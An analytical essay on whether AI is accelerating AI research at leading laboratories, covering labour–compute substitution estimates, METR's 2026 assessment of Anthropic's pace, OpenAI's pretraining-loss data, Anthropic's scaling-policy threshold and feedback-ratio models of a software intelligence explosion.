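AI help mostly adds to a laboratory's research labour, so its value depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Researchers with more time might design better experiments and need fewer of them, or they might just accumulate more ideas that they lack the compute to test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the way laboratories responded to changing prices. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. If a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute, then

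compute per researcher ∝ (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per researcher. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then changed only their measure of experiments, counting how many the laboratory could run near the scale of a leading model. They reasoned that as leading models grow, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

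The same history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using six times as much per researcher. The elasticity is then about 2.6, because 2^2.6 is about 6. Now suppose that leading models also take six times as much compute to train as before. Each full-scale experiment then costs three times as much relative to wages, but each researcher can still run the same number of them, so the elasticity is zero.

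Which answer is closer to the truth depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The optimizer Muon supports the first answer, because it carried over from the NanoGPT speedrun to large models. Improvements whose benefit depends on scale support the second, because a small test can make them look unimportant.

The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and they estimated many wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

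### Tasks and bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks, some done by machines and some by people. The effect of better AI depends on how many tasks machines do, how well they do them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. In Jones's main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which gives the model the same mathematical form as Amdahl's law.

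When machines become slightly more productive, the pace of progress rises by that improvement multiplied by their share of research spending. If machines account for a third of spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by 0.33%. Hulten's theorem uses spending shares in the same way.

For a large improvement, the gain is smaller than this rule suggests. If machines become m times as productive and their initial share of spending is s, the pace of progress rises by a factor of

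1 ÷ [1 − s × (1 − 1/√m)]²

If s is one third, doubling the productivity of machines makes progress 1.23 times as fast, and raising it tenfold makes progress 1.68 times as fast. Even infinitely productive machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast, because people still do their own tasks at the old speed. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, and the rest belong to equipment such as microscopes, the limit is 1.44 times the original speed.

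AI has a much larger effect when it takes over tasks from people. The table shows the limits in Jones's example when infinitely productive AI also takes over some of the tasks people do now.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum increase in the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25x |
| 25% | 4x |
| 50% | 9x |
| 90% | 225x |

Jones's one-third share is roughly the non-labour share of research spending across the whole US economy, so the table is not a forecast for AI laboratories. Jones suggests AI could enormously speed up progress in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. AI research is partly software design, but it also needs expensive experiments.

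The evidence for strong bottlenecks comes mainly from other fields. An earlier study of research teams, which Jones co-wrote, found a typical elasticity of about 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But it looked at how people's contributions combine, and contributions from people and machines may combine differently. Jones also points out that statistical calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand now take a computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced nearly as much.

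*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology, which lets AI do more research with the same compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A small gain such as a faster kernel has the first effect but hardly any of the second. Because it doesn't enable AI research agents to do anything new, it can't remove a human bottleneck by itself.

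### From a small gain to a research speedup

Ryan Greenblatt's rough rule estimates research input as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose a new kernel cuts the time of every training run, including experiments, by 1%. The same chips can then do 1 ÷ 0.99 = 1.0101 times as much work, which is equivalent to having 1.01% more compute. Research input rises by a factor of 1.0101^0.45, or about 0.45%. After a year, the laboratory's software is about a day and a half ahead of where it would have been.

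The benefit shrinks if the kernel speeds up only final training runs. These take roughly a tenth of research compute, so the laboratory can move only about 0.1% of its research compute to other work. Research input then rises by about 0.045%, which is worth about four hours a year.

Even the 0.45% faster pace wouldn't last, because the laboratory would reach the harder ideas sooner. In the idea production function, a permanent 0.45% rise in research input eventually leaves efficiency r × 0.45% higher than it would otherwise be, and efficiency's growth rate returns to normal.

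The same rule converts researcher uplift into research speedup. Kwa's simplest estimate for Anthropic, based on the growth in its code output, is an uplift of 2.83. With compute unchanged, the research speedup is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. If the true uplift is 1.6, as lower estimates suggest, the speedup is about 1.3. To double the pace of research, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

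These figures are for research to improve software. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, as Redwood Research assumes, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.5.

Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's rule, one year of that growth raises research input by a factor of about 1.64, almost as much as all the AI help in Kwa's estimate.

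The exponents could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory divides its budget optimally, each input's exponent should equal its share of research spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a labour exponent of one third, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 1.41 instead of 1.77. Compute would matter more, so the 1% kernel saving would raise research input by up to 0.67%.

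Greenblatt's rule also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, halfway between the views that Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support. The next table uses Greenblatt's exponents as starting weights and varies only the elasticity.

| Researcher uplift | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83x | 1x | 1.55x | 1.77x | 1.92x |
| 10x | 1x | 1.98x | 3.55x | 5.07x |
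| Unlimited | 1x | 2.22x | No limit | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute matters little at today's levels of uplift, unless extra labour is useless without more compute, but it matters a great deal once AI does most of the research. Measurements of today's speedup are therefore little help in predicting whether compute will become a bottleneck later.

### Why past data can't settle it

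Laboratories have hired more people, bought more chips and used more AI at the same time, so it is very hard to tell which of these caused their progress. Suppose staff, compute and research output all triple in a year. The three pairs of exponents below fit that history equally well, but they predict very different results when AI help raises labour alone.

| Exponent for labour | Exponent for compute | Output if both triple | Output if labour alone rises 2.83x |
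|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3x | 1.23x |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 3x | 1.77x |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3x | 2.55x |

A longer history doesn't help much if the inputs keep moving together. Erdil and colleagues had a similar problem with Bloom and colleagues' US data, where research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. They could still estimate r, which needs only the ratio of λ to β. But for estimating the two exponents separately, 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations. They couldn't rule out that research input had no effect on productivity. Stockfish gave clearer results because its developers' testing varied more independently of its efficiency.

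Research input and progress can also each cause the other. A laboratory that makes a breakthrough attracts investors, then hires people and buys chips. The data would show more input alongside more progress even if the new staff had contributed nothing. Economists usually look for something that changed the input for reasons unrelated to progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor for Stockfish but didn't find a usable one.

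A company's efficiency can also improve because a rival published a better method. Its own staff and chips are then the wrong measure of the effort behind the gain. Counting the whole field's research avoids this error but leaves one history to study instead of four.

An experiment would separate the effects of the inputs. A laboratory could randomly assign some teams more compute and others more staff or more AI agents, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be guesses, but they would at least cover changes that the historical data don't contain.

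Better records would help too, such as the researcher counts and compute breakdowns that Chan and colleagues propose. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research. Without such data, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent growth in research input comes from AI.

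## Has AI progress at the leading laboratories sped up, and is AI the cause?

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Later that month, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which shows a much sharper change of pace. Because these figures cover a whole laboratory, they include effects of AI that tests of single kernels miss, but they also include the effects of everything else that changed in the same period.

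### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of further data, including measurements from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (RL), the stage that follows it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

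The main public measurement is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The method can compare models that took different tests if enough of the tests overlap. Anthropic combines scores from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

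To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. METR used this ratio to estimate that Anthropic's progress from October 2025 on was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the data. Other choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Allowing for all this, METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the historical one, and most, but not all, of the staff involved support the estimate of about 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as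 Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly all the tasks. A saturated benchmark can't show how much better the next model is, so the newest scores, which matter most for the second slope, depend on a shrinking number of hard tests.

And AECI covers only well-specified tasks. Progress on messier work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues this from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The data give the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% success. Lengths extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times those Google observed. The gap would not affect the pace of progress if it were constant, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October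 than the extrapolations predicted.

### How much METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the fast progress that continued a year after the initial speedup in late 2025. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced that initial speedup. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup.

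An 80% share of the acceleration is a smaller share of total progress. Suppose the pace doubled from 1 to 2. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's estimates. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

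| New pace relative to the old | Speedup from AI if it caused 80% of the increase | Speedup from AI if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.23x | 1.13x |
| 1.4x | 1.30x | 1.17x |
| 2x | 1.67x | 1.33x |
| 3x | 2.14x | 1.50x |

All these figures are relative to a period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. The speedup would be somewhat larger relative to a laboratory that had no such help.

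We can also estimate the researcher uplift implied by the overall speedup. If better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, as Redwood Research assumes, software progress has to be twice as fast for overall progress to be 1.67 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, that requires an uplift of about 3.5, well above the 1.55 to 2.8 that Redwood Research and Kwa estimated for the models of early 2026. Newer models and METR's margin of error may each explain part of the difference. If overall progress were 1.3 times as fast, the implied uplift would be only 1.7, and if it were 3 times as fast, about 6.

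Cotra (2026) arrives at a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress, with most of it due to AI, and assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important. Algorithms then have to improve two to three times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is therefore 10, close to what Anthropic's staff informally report.

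The implied uplift depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, doubling the pace of software progress requires an uplift of about 3. With an elasticity of 0.5 it requires 11, and with an elasticity of zero no uplift would be enough. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore treats METR's finding as evidence against the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, though such bottlenecks could still appear later. This argument holds only if METR is right that AI was the main cause of the speed-up.

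Some specialists had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

### What readers cannot check

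Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks.

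Readers can therefore examine the AECI trend but not the reasons for the 80%. The trend alone doesn't show what caused the acceleration. To divide the acceleration between AI and other factors, an outsider would need to know at least how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving before and after October 2025, and how much the researchers thought AI had contributed to those improvements. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

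The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR writes that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it. Someone with the full report might reasonably choose a share other than 80%.

METR discloses several possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic did not pay for the work but gave METR free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

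### Did reinforcement learning reach Anthropic late?

Anthropic may have sped up because of reasoning models, as OpenAI did a year earlier. OpenAI released the first of these models, which use RL to learn to work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI also tested several kinds of trend on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models.

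In November 2026, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models did not speed up at the time. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, according to both the public ECI scores and AECI. If AI assistance had caused this second doubling on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, but they are not. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. On this view, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic began large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

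A trend for a whole industry can change because a different company takes the lead, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

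Part of this explanation is compatible with METR's account, which accepts that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. Davidson also attributes some of the speedup to RL. The disagreement is about what kept progress fast through 2026. METR's confidence about training compute is evidence against Anthropic having just begun to spend compute faster, but a new method could also have gotten more out of the same compute. METR saw data on Anthropic's RL and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Because its reasons are redacted, readers can't tell how it ruled out a late start with RL, or whether it did so completely.

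The shape of the trend is so far only weak evidence about whether AI caused the speedup. A new training method could raise the pace once, while AI assistance should keep raising it as the models improve. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores have risen in a roughly straight line since the break, which fits a one-time increase. But the public data are sparse, and after only a year a gradual increase in slope could look much like a straight line.

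### Or did Anthropic just build a larger model?

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, belongs to a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. A larger model can produce a one-time rise of several points in the best score even if research hasn't sped up.

Anthropic's own figures show such a jump. The company fitted a line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found that they improved by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but was only about one point above the line, within the normal error. If Mythos Preview had greatly sped up Anthropic's research, we might expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited, but much of the work on it may have been complete before Mythos Preview could help.

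A single jump of this size would not be enough to explain METR's estimate. A year of normal progress plus the jump gives 13.6 + 5.8, or 19.4 points, about 1.4 times the old rate. A line fitted through the scores could be steeper than that, depending on when in the year the jump occurred.

METR replies that a one-time jump alone doesn't explain the later models' scores. METR had scores for internal models that Anthropic had not released, and these moved still further from the old trend. According to Mowshowitz, the internal scores raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. With only the public models, a reader could still argue that the level had jumped once and the pace had not changed.

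dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a mixture also fits well. In this version, Mythos Preview brings a substantial jump, and progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. This fit assumes that one of the unnamed internal models belongs to the Mythos family, and with so few points each such guess matters. But the mixture is plausible, and it would mean that a sustained acceleration exists and is smaller than 1.9.

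### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data avoid some of these problems because they record pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before RL begins. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use this measure to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

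The 13 models all predicted the same text from OpenAI's own code, and none of them had trained on that text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected lines to the results. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, compared with 0.07 over more than three years at the old rate. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last.

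The sevenfold ratio does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. Loss and a capabilities index are on different scales, and no simple formula converts between them. The test also covers only OpenAI's code, so loss on other text may have fallen at a different rate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years before 2026. Then, around March, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI had meanwhile acquired far more compute than its pretraining was using. Once it had solved its technical problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and also train on much larger clusters. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model for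 GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large training run, or for several that overlapped.

A backlog like this makes progress look slower than the research was before the break, and faster than it was afterward. Over the four years, the loss fell by about 0.19, or just under 0.05 a year. A laboratory whose research advanced steadily at that pace could have produced the same graph by holding back most of its improvements until 2026.

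One comparison in OpenAI's data supports the first half of gw's account. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, although OpenAI released them almost a year apart. Pretraining had apparently made little progress in between. gw treats the account as the default that other explanations have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right, and says METR should have included it. The account also leaves some room for AI to have helped solve the technical problems or shortened the time between the later runs. If the backlog explains most of the fall in loss, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

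### Anthropic's curve, and why the measures disagree

On 4 December Anthropic published its own pretraining loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, presented the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a reply to Pachocki, who had suggested that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

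Kaplan is less convinced that loss can serve as a limit. A company barred from lowering its loss has an incentive to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own. The company could also use the wait to find better training methods, then progress faster when the limit is lifted.

Loss has the same weakness when used to measure a laboratory's pace, because it leaves out whatever happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. That 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the reasoning era. Much of the gain came from RL, so someone who looked only at loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress.

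In 2026 the measures disagreed in the other direction. OpenAI's loss suddenly began to fall faster, but neither ECI nor MCI, the capabilities index that Kinniment and colleagues use at METR, shows a matching break. On 5 December METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (words or parts of words), according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Pretraining loss measures predictions one token at a time, but a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a benchmark question. Its score therefore depends both on how good each prediction is and on how much the model gains from a long chain of them.

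If a new base model predicted text much better than its predecessor but gained less from thinking longer, its loss would improve sharply while its benchmark scores stayed on the old trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it says has had less review than its usual research.

If the hypothesis is right, the fall in loss and the steady growth of the indices can both be real, and the pace of progress depends on which abilities matter. For AI research, how well an agent performs over a long task is probably more relevant than how well it predicts the next token. The indices come closer to measuring long-task performance, but they have other problems, including saturation and tuning to benchmarks.

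### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI in the version that took effect in July 2026. Cotra describes two conditions for reaching it. First, Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause is plausibly AI doing AI research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

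METR had already criticised how Anthropic assessed this kind of risk. METR wrote that, without other evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the February 2026 risk report, which rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low. It objected to the weak staff survey and to the argument's focus on full automation, which overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before that point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

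In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

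METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

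Cotra had argued four days earlier that METR's findings already put Anthropic past the threshold. The announcement doesn't confirm this, because the policy allows Anthropic to count either observed or expected progress, and the company chose expected progress. The announcement shows that Anthropic expected a doubling soon enough to act on it, but it is weak evidence that the company had measured one.

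No available measurement could have settled whether progress had sped up by slightly more or slightly less than a factor of 2. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already giving researchers some help, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's ratio overstates the acceleration if the earlier period was unusually slow, which METR thinks is possible, and if AI was already speeding up research then, the ratio omits that part of AI's contribution.

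### What a total can say about small gains

Measuring a whole laboratory's progress puts an upper limit on the combined effect of AI's contributions. Suppose Anthropic's software efficiency used to triple every year and now grows twice as fast, so it multiplies by 9 each year, three times as much as before. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it accounts for a factor of 3^0.8, or about 2.4, of that additional factor of 3.

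About 88 separate gains of 1% in a year would compound to a factor of 2.4. Eight such gains compound to a factor of 1.083, about a tenth of AI's part on a logarithmic scale. So if someone found that AI systems had made eight improvements of this size at Anthropic, most of the acceleration would still need another explanation.

But two inventions that each made training 1.55 times as efficient would also produce a factor of 2.4, as would many mixtures of large and small gains. METR's public report does not break down the acceleration by stage of training. Its finding that AI can't yet make major contributions by itself suggests that AI helped mainly by assisting people and doing smaller pieces of work. Those people may still have made a few large discoveries, in which case small gains in kernels and schedulers would account for little of the total.

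A single small gain also could not be detected in the total. In this example, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the pace corresponds to an additional factor of 1.7 to 7.2. Removing a 1% improvement would change that factor by 1%, far less than the uncertainty.

The limit applies only to the net effect on capabilities. Research gets harder as the easier ideas run out, so AI may have contributed more than a factor of 2.4 just to keep the pace up. Savings that a company uses to serve more customers, as OpenAI may have done with its faster serving kernels, would not show up in a capabilities index or pretraining loss.

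## How can compounding be told apart from a series of one-off gains?

When a laboratory's pace doubles, the cause may be feedback or an unusually good year for one-off gains. The two can look the same on a graph for the first year or so. To tell them apart, researchers have to estimate the feedback ratio, which is the percentage gain that a 1% gain causes in the next round of research.

### Three steps from one gain to the next

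In an analysis of METR's findings at Anthropic, Davidson splits the feedback into three steps:

1. More capable models provide more research labour, counting the quality of the work as well as the quantity.
2. More labour adds to total research effort, which also depends on compute.
3. More effort produces more capable models.

Each step has an elasticity, and the feedback ratio is the product of the three. Suppose a 1% rise in capability adds 0.8% to research labour, a 1% rise in labour adds 0.55% to research effort, and a 1% rise in effort adds 1.2% to capability. Then

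feedback ratio = 0.8 × 0.55 × 1.2 ≈ 0.53

Capability here means effective compute, so a model is 1% more capable if it performs as well as one trained with 1% more compute. Measuring capability on a different scale would change the first and third elasticities in opposite directions but leave the ratio the same.

The 0.8 is invented, and the 0.55 is the labour exponent in Greenblatt's rule. The third elasticity is essentially r, the returns to research. Its value of 1.2 is the central one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Houlden simulate AI improving itself with a fixed amount of compute.

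With a ratio of 0.53, a 1% gain causes a second gain of 0.53%, which causes a third of 0.28% and a fourth of 0.15%. The gains shrink toward zero and add up to 1% ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 2.1%. At a ratio of exactly 1, the gains would stay the same size, and above 1, each would be larger than the one before.

| Feedback ratio | Fifth follow-on gain | Total from a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001% | 1.1% |
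| 0.53 | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | Grows by 1% every round |
| 1.1 | 1.6% | Grows faster every round |

A ratio below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. Laboratories add people and chips every year, and with a ratio of 0.53, every 1% of progress from these additions eventually becomes 2.1%. Progress would settle at about twice its pace without feedback. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled therefore doesn't imply a ratio above 1. If feedback caused all of the doubling and the pace has already settled, a ratio of 0.5 would explain it.

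Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from real data. On their figures, one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about 15% more efficiency, and r is about 1, so feedback can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a feedback ratio of about 0.6.

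Even that ratio is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, and the calculation treats researcher uplift as total research effort. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift raises effort only 2.1-fold, which lowers the ratio to about 0.3. But the most recent points probably added more than the earliest ones, so the ratio could have been well above average by the end of the period. Cunningham and colleagues also think it is rising, and do not rule out that it will soon pass 1.

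### What METR's findings imply for each step

Davidson made the largest revision to the estimate for the first step. Anthropic's capability scores rose in one year by about as much as they would ordinarily rise in two, and this added more research labour than Davidson had expected from an increase of that size. Some evidence suggests that the quality of the labour has improved too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

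The second step changed less. Davidson first wrote, on 12 November, that the speedup "rules out" strong views about compute bottlenecks, but six days later revised this to say that it counts against the most extreme of them. A twofold speedup can't test the view that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

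The third step also looks a little stronger, since some of the speedup seems to have come from progress getting easier. Davidson says that people who doubt AI caused the speedup should raise their estimate of this step more, because something has to explain the faster progress. This doesn't hold if hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster, which outsiders can't check.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way".

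### Would full automation push the ratio above 1?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). While people do part of the research, better software can't increase the number of people. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The first elasticity is then at least 1, and higher if each AI researcher also gets better. If compute for experiments isn't a constraint, the second elasticity is 1 as well, and the feedback ratio is at least as large as r.

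The best evidence for their conclusion comes from estimates of r. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, and most other published estimates for software are close to 1 or above it. If r is 1.2, full automation would raise the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2, and progress would accelerate without any new chips.

Automation alone does not guarantee this. If r is 0.8, the pace of progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then gradually slows, because each round of improvements adds too little to the workforce to offset the added difficulty of finding the next. The jump could still be large. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates afterwards.

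Davidson and Houlden's simulation includes limits besides r. Duplicated work becomes a bigger problem when there are millions of AI researchers. Software also can't improve forever, so even an r well above 1 has to fall eventually. How far an explosion could go depends on how far software is from its limit.

### The reply from compute bottlenecks

The main objection is to the second step. Epoch AI's researchers have been among the leading sceptics of an explosion driven by software alone. Two of them, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that automating ordinary jobs will contribute more to economic growth than automating research. An Epoch AI post quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that if experiments and ideas complement each other, software can drive an acceleration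 only until compute runs short.

How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two start out equally important, an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most

2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity and is below 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
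| 0.7 | 5x |
| 0.83 | About 30x |
| 0.9 | About 500x |
| 1 or more | No limit |

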